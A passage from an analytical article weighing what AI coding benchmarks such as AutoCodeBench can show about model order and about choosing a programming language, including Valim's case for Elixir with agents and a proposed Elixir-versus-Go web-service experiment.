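Valim also argues that Elixir suits coding agents because its compiler gives detailed warnings without stopping the work, a web application often needs only the Phoenix framework and a database, and a running program is easy to inspect. He acknowledges that he has no data for this argument. His company, Dashbit, makes Tidewave, a tool that lets agents inspect a running application, so the company benefits if developers accept the argument.

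None of the three rankings tests the argument about agents properly. AutoCodeBench and the LeetCode test gave the models no tools. Endoh's agent had tools, but its task was to build a small Git without a web server or database, which gave Elixir's advantages little chance to matter. Chou and colleagues found that error messages help. Over three rounds of corrections, DeepSeek-V3's average score across all the languages rose from 48.1% to 59.7%. That supports giving models feedback in general, but it does not show whether Elixir's feedback is better than Go's or Python's.

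### Which claims a ranking can support

AutoCodeBench is still useful for ranking models. When the team removed the easy problems from its 3,600-problem sample, scores fell by about 20 points, but the five models stayed in the same order except that o3 and DeepSeek-V3 swapped third and fourth place.

In Elixir, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scored 81.8% and o3 scored 80.8%, a difference of two problems out of 198, which is too small to rank one above the other with confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro trailed by more than ten points, a gap large enough to take seriously.

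The table assumes enough tasks per cell and a stated rule for failures.

| Kind of ranking | Order of models within a language | Language gap | Choice of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language only, such as Kotlin's | Yes, for setups of model and harness | No | No |
| Different problems in each language, such as AutoCodeBench | Yes, for similar problems | No | No |
| The same problems in each language, such as the LeetCode test | Yes, for similar problems | Yes, for similar problems | Only if the team's work resembles them |
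| Games scored by percentile, such as Gert Labs | Only together with the success rate | Only with equal games and models, and with failures counted | Weakly |
| One program in many languages, such as Endoh's | No, if it tests one model | Only for that program | A hint for similar programs |

Choosing a language is the hardest use of a ranking to justify, because the choice depends on libraries, running costs and the team's ability to check the code as well as on a model's pass rate. An agent could do a little worse in Elixir than in Go on identical puzzles and still build a better web service in Elixir, if Valim is right that the service needs fewer separate parts in Elixir.

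A team could test that. It would specify a small web service by the requests it must answer, have the same agent build it in Elixir and in Go, and then ask for several changes to each version. Hidden tests would send requests to the finished services, so the same tests would work for both languages. The agent should be allowed to use the usual framework in each, since a ban on Phoenix would remove much of what Valim says makes Elixir suitable. The team would need several such services that resemble its own work, and it should choose them before anyone sees a score.
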